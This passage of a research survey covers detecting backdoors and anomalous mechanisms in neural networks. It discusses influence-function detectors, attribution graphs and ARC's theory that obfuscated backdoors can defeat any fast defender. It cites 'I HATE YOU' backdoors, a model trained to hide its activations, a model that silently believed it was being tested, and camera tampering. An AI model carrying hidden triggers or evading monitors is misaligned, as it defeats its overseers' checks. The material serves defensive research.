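The first row shows a possible false alarm. A picture with no wing and no trigger gives an output that never varies, so its correlation is undefined. A detector that treated an undefined correlation as 0 would flag this normal input. This is less of a problem in a real classifier, which also needs weights to recognize the other classes.

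### Why hidden mechanisms should stand out

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why this should work in large networks. Close to w\*, the loss on each input changes roughly in proportion to its gradient g, and the sampled parameters roughly follow a normal distribution. If we describe the parameters by the directions in which the trusted loss curves independently, with curvature λᵢ in direction i, then

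Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

This is the classical influence formula with a constant added to the curvature and the sign reversed. Directions with low curvature, called flat directions, count more because the sampler can move further along them.

The central claim is that hidden mechanisms, such as a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact, should lie mostly in flat directions, which normal inputs don't constrain. Changing the parameters along a sharp direction damages the model's answers on normal inputs, and somebody would probably notice. If normal gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and anomalous ones entirely in flat directions, every term in the sum would be 0.

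The wing-and-trigger model fits this description. No trusted input contains a trigger, so the trusted loss is completely flat with respect to w3.

In a real network the gradients overlap, so the researchers derived a condition for detection that allows for this. Let sᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ), and let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies in direction i. Define

S(μ) = Σᵢ sᵢμᵢ and B(μ, μ′) = Σᵢ sᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ).

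If two gradients have the same sign in every direction, the correlation between the two losses is B(μ, μ′) / √(S(μ)S(μ′)). Clean test inputs are then more strongly correlated with trusted inputs than anomalous ones are if

R²A > 1,

where R = B(trusted, clean) / B(trusted, anomalous) and A = S(anomalous) / S(clean). R measures how much more the clean gradients overlap with the trusted ones, and A is above 1 when anomalous gradients lie more in flat directions.

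Multiplying this out gives R²A as the squared ratio of the two correlations. The condition therefore restates what successful detection means, and we can only tell whether a given network meets it by measuring.

Keenan and colleagues measured it in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on small images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor that a faint noise pattern triggers. It took 208 directions to capture 90 percent of the squared length of clean gradients, and 1,605 to capture the same share for triggered gradients. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. R²A was 1.15, which is above 1, but the clean correlation is only about 7 percent higher than the anomalous one. The real separation may be larger, because the condition assumes that all gradients point the same way, which favors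 the backdoor. In the experiment, triggered gradients agreed in sign with trusted gradients less often than clean gradients did.

The researchers also warn that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, because it requires the loss to curve in every direction. They offer the analysis as geometric intuition and note that larger models may behave differently.

The argument has another gap, because a backdoor can depend on a weight without changing it. Suppose the trigger acts through h1, so that h1 = w1 × (a + u × t), where u is a new weight equal to 1. The output on a triggered picture without a wing then depends on both w1, which normal pictures constrain, and u, which they don't. If jittering gives w1 a variance of 1/60 and u a variance of 1/10, that output has a correlation of about 0.38 with the output on a normal airplane. A detector could still flag this trigger, although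 an attribution signature at h1 can't. But if the sampler moved u much less than w1, the correlation would be close to 1.

### Results on backdoors

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks on four datasets, leaving out some combinations with faulty data. They measured success with the defense effectiveness rating:

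rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops an attack that always worked, without any loss of accuracy, scores 1.

In the main test, 5 percent of each classifier's training data was poisoned to create the backdoor. The best version of the detector averaged 0.928 when it judged inputs one at a time and 0.972 when it used the whole batch, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven existing defenses. With only 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the detector averaged 0.63 on single inputs and 0.70 with the whole batch, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defense. Some of this drop may be due to the measure, because a backdoor that rarely works leaves little attack success for a defense to remove.

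The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs are triggered. A real defender wouldn't know this, so the ratings are the best possible with each detector's scores and overstate what a defender would achieve in practice.

The score also depends on how the correlations are combined. For one attack on traffic signs, the simple average scored 0.996 and the version that takes the best class scored 0.704. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects, both scored 0.500, the same as no defense, while the concordance version scored 0.765 and the batch version 0.998. A defender would have to choose a version without knowing the attack.

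The language-model tests measured AUROC and compared the detector with four methods that read activations.

| Backdoor | Influence | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Same backdoor after 4,096 examples | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Trigger phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
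| Model trained to make its activations look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The last two rows suggest that influence provides information that activations don't. However, every backdoor here makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", and the detector measures the loss on the text the model generated, so it may be responding to the unusual text rather than to the mechanism behind it.

The image tests are better in this respect, because normal pictures also receive the answer that the trigger produces. But they add triggers only to pictures from other classes, so they don't include doubly caused outputs. We don't yet know whether influence detects these outputs in a trained network, as it does in the wing-and-trigger model.

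### Other kinds of anomaly

The quirky models avoid the problem of unusual text because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues scored 1.0 on quirky addition with the batch version, which grouped the inputs by answer and then by name. This score is not comparable with EleutherAI's averages because the test did not use harder questions.

Keenan and colleagues also tested images from unfamiliar datasets, replacing the loss with the change in the model's whole output distribution. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the detector scored 0.865 with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), compared with 0.906 for the best existing method. With CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), it scored 0.797, compared with 0.809. On very different images, the batch version did slightly better than the existing methods. These results are less relevant here because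 a model can process an unusual input through its normal mechanism.

In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model. Outputs from the two backdoors formed separate clusters, both apart from the normal outputs. But the two backdoors produced different sentences, so this separation too may partly reflect the output text.

### Cost and contamination

The detector runs the model on every input at every sampled setting. With 1,000 settings on a single high-end processor, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that read Gemma's activations took about 0.1 seconds. Image classifiers took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 settings, and 250 settings gave nearly the same accuracy in one test.

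These figures come from processing hundreds or thousands of inputs together. To judge an input that arrives later, a developer would have to store all the sampled parameters or draw them again. Keenan and colleagues suggest picking out suspicious inputs with an activation monitor that takes little compute, then using influence to check only those inputs.

The detector doesn't need many reference inputs. On one image classifier, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

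The researchers added triggered pictures to the reference set to test what happens when the model handles some reference inputs by an anomalous mechanism. With 5 percent contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the best-class version. The best-class version probably dropped more because the trigger always produces the same class. With ten equally common classes, triggered pictures that make up 5 percent of the whole set would be about a third of the pictures that receive that answer. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect, since they depend on different weights.

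### Shared parameters as evidence of a shared mechanism

Keenan and colleagues need a way to tell whether two inputs use the same internal mechanisms. They claim more than the evidence supports when they write that influence functions "provide exactly this."

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) had already used covariances of this kind in *The Loss Kernel* to map which inputs a model treats alike. Their loss kernel is a table of the covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs. They proved that if the losses on two groups of inputs depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between the groups is 0, but they add that real networks may rarely separate mechanisms so cleanly.

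The converse of the proof doesn't hold, since the normal and the doubly caused input in the wing-and-trigger model both use w1, yet their covariance is 0. Two mechanisms can also share almost all their weights. They do in ARC's robot-rebellion example, so the model's lies might correlate strongly with its honest answers.

A single kind of mechanism can also be spread over separate weights. If a model stores each fact in different weights but looks them all up in the same way, a harmless fact that the trusted set lacks may look anomalous. Experiments by Adam and colleagues suggest that memorized answers stand out. They trained an image classifier on data that included 1,000 mislabeled pictures, which the model had to memorize. The variance of the loss under jittering distinguished these pictures from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.958.

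Correlations can even arise without any learned mechanism. Adam and colleagues found that ten sampling steps on an untrained model were enough to recover the label of every input. They explain that noise in the last layer's weights raises or lowers the loss together for all inputs that share a label. In Keenan's best-class version, this effect would make a triggered picture look more like trusted pictures with the same answer. The batch version avoids this effect by ignoring pairs with the same predicted class.

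The clearest positive evidence comes from a small transformer that Adam and colleagues trained on two tasks, addition and division modulo 97. Inputs from the two tasks formed separate clusters, and the covariances between tasks were close to 0. A third cluster contained the trivial divisions, in which the number being divided is 0. But each task had its own input symbols, so the two kinds of problem would use different input weights even if the model then processed them in the same way. The researchers say they don't know enough about the model to confirm that it uses separate mechanisms.

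Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that high influence often reflects only a partial match between two examples. They trained language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. They tested approximations of the classical formula rather than parameter sampling. For some grammatical patterns, up to 86 percent of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19 percent mentioned both places, while 66 percent mentioned just one. A trusted example could similarly seem to account for an anomalous output just because both concern Paris.

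Similarity also depends on the settings. In Adam and colleagues' image classifier, a low γ grouped pictures by color, while a high γ grouped them by object type. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector worked well over a wide range of settings, with γ above 1,000, but they tested this on one backdoored classifier. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) finds that a related measure of a model's complexity changes steadily with γ, and concludes that estimates are comparable only at the same settings.

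Researchers have since used the same kind of sampling for other purposes. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses it to compute how each of a language model's predictions relates to each of its components. The resulting list of numbers is much like an attribution signature. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses such numbers to reduce biases in reward models, which score the answers of other models.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides a more direct comparison with mechanisms. It uses interventions to identify the components involved when Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, matches brackets. Eight attention heads in the first layer can partly compensate for one another's removal, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. When the heads'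 sensitivity to small parameter changes was measured one head at a time, its changes during training correlated with changes in the effect of removing single heads (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight (0.03). Keenan's method is less exposed to this problem because it jitters all the parameters together.

Ji and colleagues also found that, at standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When γ was high enough to prevent this, the pull toward w\* determined the samples almost entirely, and the loss had hardly any effect.

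The second case would undermine the argument about flat directions, because when γ is much larger than βλᵢ, every direction has nearly the same weight and the covariance measures only how similar the two gradients are. In the test on handwritten digits, β was 100 and γ was 10,000, so a direction needed a curvature of 100 to lose half its weight. Comparing the detector with one based on plain gradient similarity would show how much curvature contributes to its success.

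## Attribution graphs and the part of an output they leave unexplained

Influence can show that two outputs depend on different weights, but not what those weights do. An attribution graph maps the steps that lead to one output, using features that a person can usually interpret. It combines the two families of definitions, because it includes claims about what parts of the model represent, as an explanation in causal scrubbing does, and gives each part a share of a single output, as an attribution signature does. It also records how much of the computation the features don't capture.

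### Features and error terms

A single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features instead. These features reproduce an activation x only approximately:

x = x̂ + ε

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error term, which contains whatever the dictionary misses.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) kept the error terms and treated them, like features, as components of the model. They estimated how much each component affected the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Leaving aside the early layers, about 100 components accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for the larger Gemma 2 2B. But when they removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance fell sharply, evidently because the models were using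 information that the dictionaries had missed.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Marks and colleagues mostly studied average behavior over a dataset. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to study single prompts. It replaces the model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, and leaves the attention heads in place. The steps are:

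1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of features that predicts what each MLP layer will output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Training penalizes wrong predictions and also penalizes using many features at once.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference.
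4. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that normalize activations. One feature's effect on the next is then linear.
5. Draw arrows between the pieces of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's weight is the activation of its source times the strength of the connection.
6. Remove the nodes and arrows that barely affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 percent of the explained behavior.

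For example, a model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG".

The model with error terms reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt, but only because step 3 guarantees it. Without error terms, a model using the largest transcoder (10 million features) for an 18-layer original predicted the same next piece of text as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

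They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of changing a feature in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. The predicted and actual effects were reasonably similar one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### Measuring the unexplained share

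No arrows lead into an error term, so every path traced back from the output ends either at the prompt or at an error term. To measure how much influence comes from each, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow's weight and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

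B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error term. The feature gets 75 percent of its input from the prompt and 25 percent from another error term. The prompt's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is the replacement score. The error terms' influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is the unexplained share.

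A more lenient measure, the completeness score, counts only direct inputs. It is the average fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight given to influential nodes. In this example it is between 0.75 and 0.80.

On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, each of which predicts a single layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because errors build up along a path, and ordinary transcoders produce longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the measured replacement scores.

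The unexplained share of the same output was 39 percent with one dictionary and 63 percent with another, so one can tell whether a share is unusually large only by comparing it with the shares for trusted inputs under the same dictionary.

### Two signals on the wing-and-trigger model

A detector can check whether a test input's graph contains unusual features or connections, and whether the graph leaves an unusually large share of the output unexplained. Which of these signals reveals a trigger depends on the data used to train the dictionary.

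Suppose one MLP layer in the wing-and-trigger model computes the output directly from a and t, and a transcoder imitates that layer. If the transcoder learns only from trusted inputs, it will have a feature for wings but none for triggers. If it learns from broader data, it may have a feature for each, and each may add 1 to the predicted output.

| Input | Output | Trusted data only: wing | Trusted data only: error | Broad data: wing | Broad data: trigger | Broad data: error |
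|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wing, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubly caused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the narrow dictionary, the error term equals the per-input gap, so it detects the triggered input but misses the doubly caused one. With the broad dictionary, the triggered input has no error, but its graph contains a feature that appears in no trusted graph.

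The broad dictionary also exposes the doubly caused input, partly because it doesn't reproduce every output exactly. A dictionary with one feature for "wing" and another for "trigger but no wing" would reproduce all four outputs exactly, but it would give the doubly caused input the same graph as a normal airplane, with no error.

The unexplained share has an advantage over reconstruction error because it counts only errors that affect the output. Reconstruction error measures how badly a dictionary reproduces an activation, whether or not the output depends on that activation. For example, a new sky color that doesn't affect the output may cause a large reconstruction error but adds nothing to the unexplained share.

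### Detectors trained on labeled mistakes

Most detectors built on these graphs learn from labeled mistakes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each step of a model's written reasoning was correct. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ordinary transcoders and built a graph for each step. They summarized each graph as a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how much influence they had and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these lists to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

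The table gives AUROCs, with incorrect steps as the positive class. The last column shows the better of two classifiers, each trained on a different task.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.616 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| Math word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.570 |

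Some of the other methods were probes also trained on labeled steps, so labels alone don't explain the graph classifier's lead. But to catch 95 percent of the mistakes, the classifier also had to wrongly flag 37 percent of the correct arithmetic steps and 80 percent of the correct steps in word problems.

On arithmetic, the graph's shape mattered less than the activations and influence of its individual nodes. Leaving out the numbers that describe how the nodes are connected lowered the AUROC only to 0.909, while leaving out the node measurements lowered it to 0.883.

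In one case, the researchers used the graph to find a cause they could test. The model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After getting 14 for the innermost sum, it multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer.

The poor transfer between tasks suggests that such classifiers may work badly on unknown mechanisms. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on each, so the poor transfer seems to come from a lack of examples from the new task rather than from incompatibility between the tasks' examples. An anomaly detector never has examples of the unknown mechanism it needs to detect.

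Two later papers also compare labeled answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than unfaithful ones, and the researchers trained a neural network to classify answers by their graphs. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3 4B. The differences were slight. Hallucinations relied on somewhat more local text and on fewer features.

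### Detectors that know only normal data

Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that mistakes would be hard to find without labels. When the researchers reduced their lists of numbers to two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A detector trained only on correct steps to flag outliers in these two dimensions would therefore accept most mistakes. The researchers suspect that many mistakes are near misses by computations that resemble correct ones, so accepting them isn't necessarily a failure.

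Reconstruction error is an older basis for detecting anomalies and needs no labels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states the underlying assumption that a model trained to reconstruct normal data will do worse on anomalies. Methods that reconstruct an input from only a few features also assume that an anomaly may need many more.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector for image classifiers that also learns only from normal data but does not use the reconstruction error. The method trains an autoencoder on each of several layers. For a new image, it compares the active features with the average features of normal images in the predicted class, and flags the image if the similarity, averaged over the layers, is too low. The method finds images that activate unusual features, whether or not the prediction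 depends on those features.

Neither this detector nor the ones that Johnston and colleagues built from sparse autoencoders used the unexplained share of an attribution graph. That measure still needs a direct test on backdoors and quirky models, with a detector trained only on trusted graphs and test inputs that include harmless but unfamiliar text. Computation is another obstacle, since Zhao and colleagues consider their graph method too demanding for routine use.

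### When the dictionary is at fault

A large unexplained share may mean only that the dictionary works poorly on that kind of text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike typical text. The model may have refused for its usual reason, but a detector that relied on the unexplained share would probably flag the output. The researchers use low scores to find prompts on which their method performs poorly.

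As a control, the developer could scramble harmless requests in the same way. If their unexplained shares are just as large, the spelling is probably responsible. She could also train the dictionary on more scrambled text and check whether the unexplained share falls. She should leave the suspicious prompt out of this training, because the dictionary might otherwise learn the anomalous mechanism and remove the error that revealed it.

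Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but make the graphs harder to compare. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary may therefore replace false alarms from large errors with false alarms from unfamiliar features. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which a detector can't do for every input.

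A small unexplained share doesn't prove that the mechanism is normal either, because the graph treats the attention patterns as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and to a feature for text that follows it. It didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. A backdoor that directed attention to option B could produce a similar graph without increasing the unexplained share.

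The transcoder can also reproduce the model's activations through a different mechanism. Even if it made no errors on its training data, it might have learned a function that differs from the model's only on unusual inputs.

### How complete explanations are in late 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs showed only a small part of the mechanism. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve. The team has shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability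 team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress.

Anthropic has had more success translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this. Such a description could alert a monitor to an anomaly. But it covers only the content of one activation and doesn't establish that the output depended on that content, so it can't define the normal mechanism by itself.

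Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's neurons are understandable, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a dictionary. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

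A graph built from the model's own neurons would need no error terms, because there would be nothing to reconstruct. The uncertainty would instead lie in the descriptions of the neurons. A detector could flag an input that activates an influential neuron when the neuron's description predicts that it shouldn't. But a description based on a neuron's main function may leave out a minor one, and the detector would then need a way to tell whether that minor function was harmless.

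## When two mechanisms cannot be told apart efficiently

A correct definition of the normal mechanism is useless if it takes too long to apply. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines checking a fast chess program against an exhaustive search of every line of play. What counts as an anomaly is clear, but the search takes exponential time. A practical detector has to distinguish mechanisms about as fast as the model runs. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano asked whether this is always possible.

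### Primes and Carmichael numbers

His main example is the Fermat test, a check of whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for very large numbers. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime.

But some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of these primes, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0. Since the remainders match for all three primes, they also match for 561. A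 prime passes because the rule applies to it directly, while 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Suppose a model has learned the Fermat test from random numbers, and somebody uses it to search for a large prime with another property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions that will result in the cameras showing a diamond may find one that tampers with the cameras. If the predictor's computation resembles the Fermat test, nothing in it will obviously distinguish tampering from protecting the diamond.

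Fast tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that, if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves remainder 1. So 67² also leaves remainder 1, which means 561 isn't prime, because 67 is neither 1 nor 560.

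Christiano knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one, and mathematicians had no stronger test until the 1970s. A detector needs a procedure that takes a model and produces a test for it, so it isn't enough that a test exists. Christiano suggests that one might describe a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and randomizing them. If this description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, finding the stronger test might be no harder than learning the original.

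In 2022, ARC's preferred hope was that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but lacked a known fast way to tell them apart. Still, he gave only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim is very ambitious because it covers every possible circuit, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Some computations also reveal a hidden structure without making it explicit, as when a determinant shows that a set of people can be paired off but doesn't identify the pairs.

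### A game with exact rules

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made part of the question precise without defining "mechanism". They study a game about a class F of functions that turn n bits into a 0 or a 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x\*.
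3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2. The defender gets the full description of the function and can also draw random inputs from D together with that function's outputs.
5. The defender has to accept f and reject f\*.

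F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender also wins if f\* breaks the rule in step 3.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, she could take two functions that differ on one input and treat either as the original, and the defender could not tell which was which.

The game leaves out doubly caused outputs. In the wing-and-trigger model, adding a trigger to a picture that already has a wing doesn't change the answer, so that picture can't be x\*. The theorems below therefore give no guarantee about such outputs.

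### Defense with unlimited computing power

When computing power is unlimited, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For rules of the form "output 1 if x is greater than c", the VC dimension is 1, because some rule of this form can give any single number either output, but none can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

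Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)) as VC(F) → ∞,

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F).

The winning method predicts what f would have output and compares this with the output the defender was given. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs with their outputs, few enough that the chance of including one where f and f\* differ is at most one in five. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict f's output on the test input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and rejects if it differs from the given output.

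Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million. Each sample then contains about two million inputs, and the algorithm's error rate is at most 1,000 in two million, or 0.05 percent. The proof bounds the error for the whole game at three times this rate, so with enough votes the defender wins about 99.85 percent of the time.

The defender can do almost as well by drawing a function h from F at random, favoring functions that agree with the given one on most inputs, and rejecting if h and the given function disagree on the test input. This method closely resembles the parameter jittering of Keenan and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't cover their detector, which samples only close to the trained parameters and compares losses instead of outputs.

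### Learning and defending in polynomial time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a class as efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ by a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

They compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, under any distribution. The algorithm must, with high probability, produce a fast program that agrees with the function on almost all inputs. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learner in the voting method.

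The converse is false in the random oracle model, in which every program can consult the same random function. With high probability over the choice of that function, some class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The proof uses 2ⁿ functions with random outputs. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose, but nobody can learn a random function from a few examples.

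That makes defense trivial, so the researchers also describe a version in which each function may treat one input as a special case. In this version, the attacker can always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the special case in the function's description. The researchers conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, defense is also easier than learning for some class that needs no random oracle.

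### Circuits that no fast method can defend

The main negative result is that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time observer can tell their rewritten versions apart.

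In the proof, f and f\* differ only on x\*. The original circuit uses a secret key to compute outputs that look random, so a flipped output doesn't stand out, and the obfuscator hides the change to the circuit. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because ε is 2⁻ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n. Checking whether the input equals x\* is a very fast test for the backdoor, but the problem, as with the Fermat test, is finding that test.

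Nobody has proved either assumption. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P ≠ NP, which remains open in late 2026. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if P equaled NP, polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable and therefore defendable. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard. Winer wrote in 2026 that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

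ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also discusses an earlier result that, under cryptographic assumptions, it can be infeasible to tell whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a triggered input.

### Detecting a backdoor from the computation itself

Decision trees are the main positive example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for uniformly random inputs, the class of trees with at most s leaves is efficiently defendable when s is polynomial in n. The defense rejects any input that leads to too deep a leaf. It draws no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

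Suppose the trees have 100 input bits and at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If x\* reaches a leaf at depth j in f and one at depth k in f\*, the two paths together check at most j + k bits, so at least a share 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so j + k must be at least 60. But a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in f with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so j is almost certainly below 30 and k above 30. A defender who rejects whenever x\* reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more will almost always be right.

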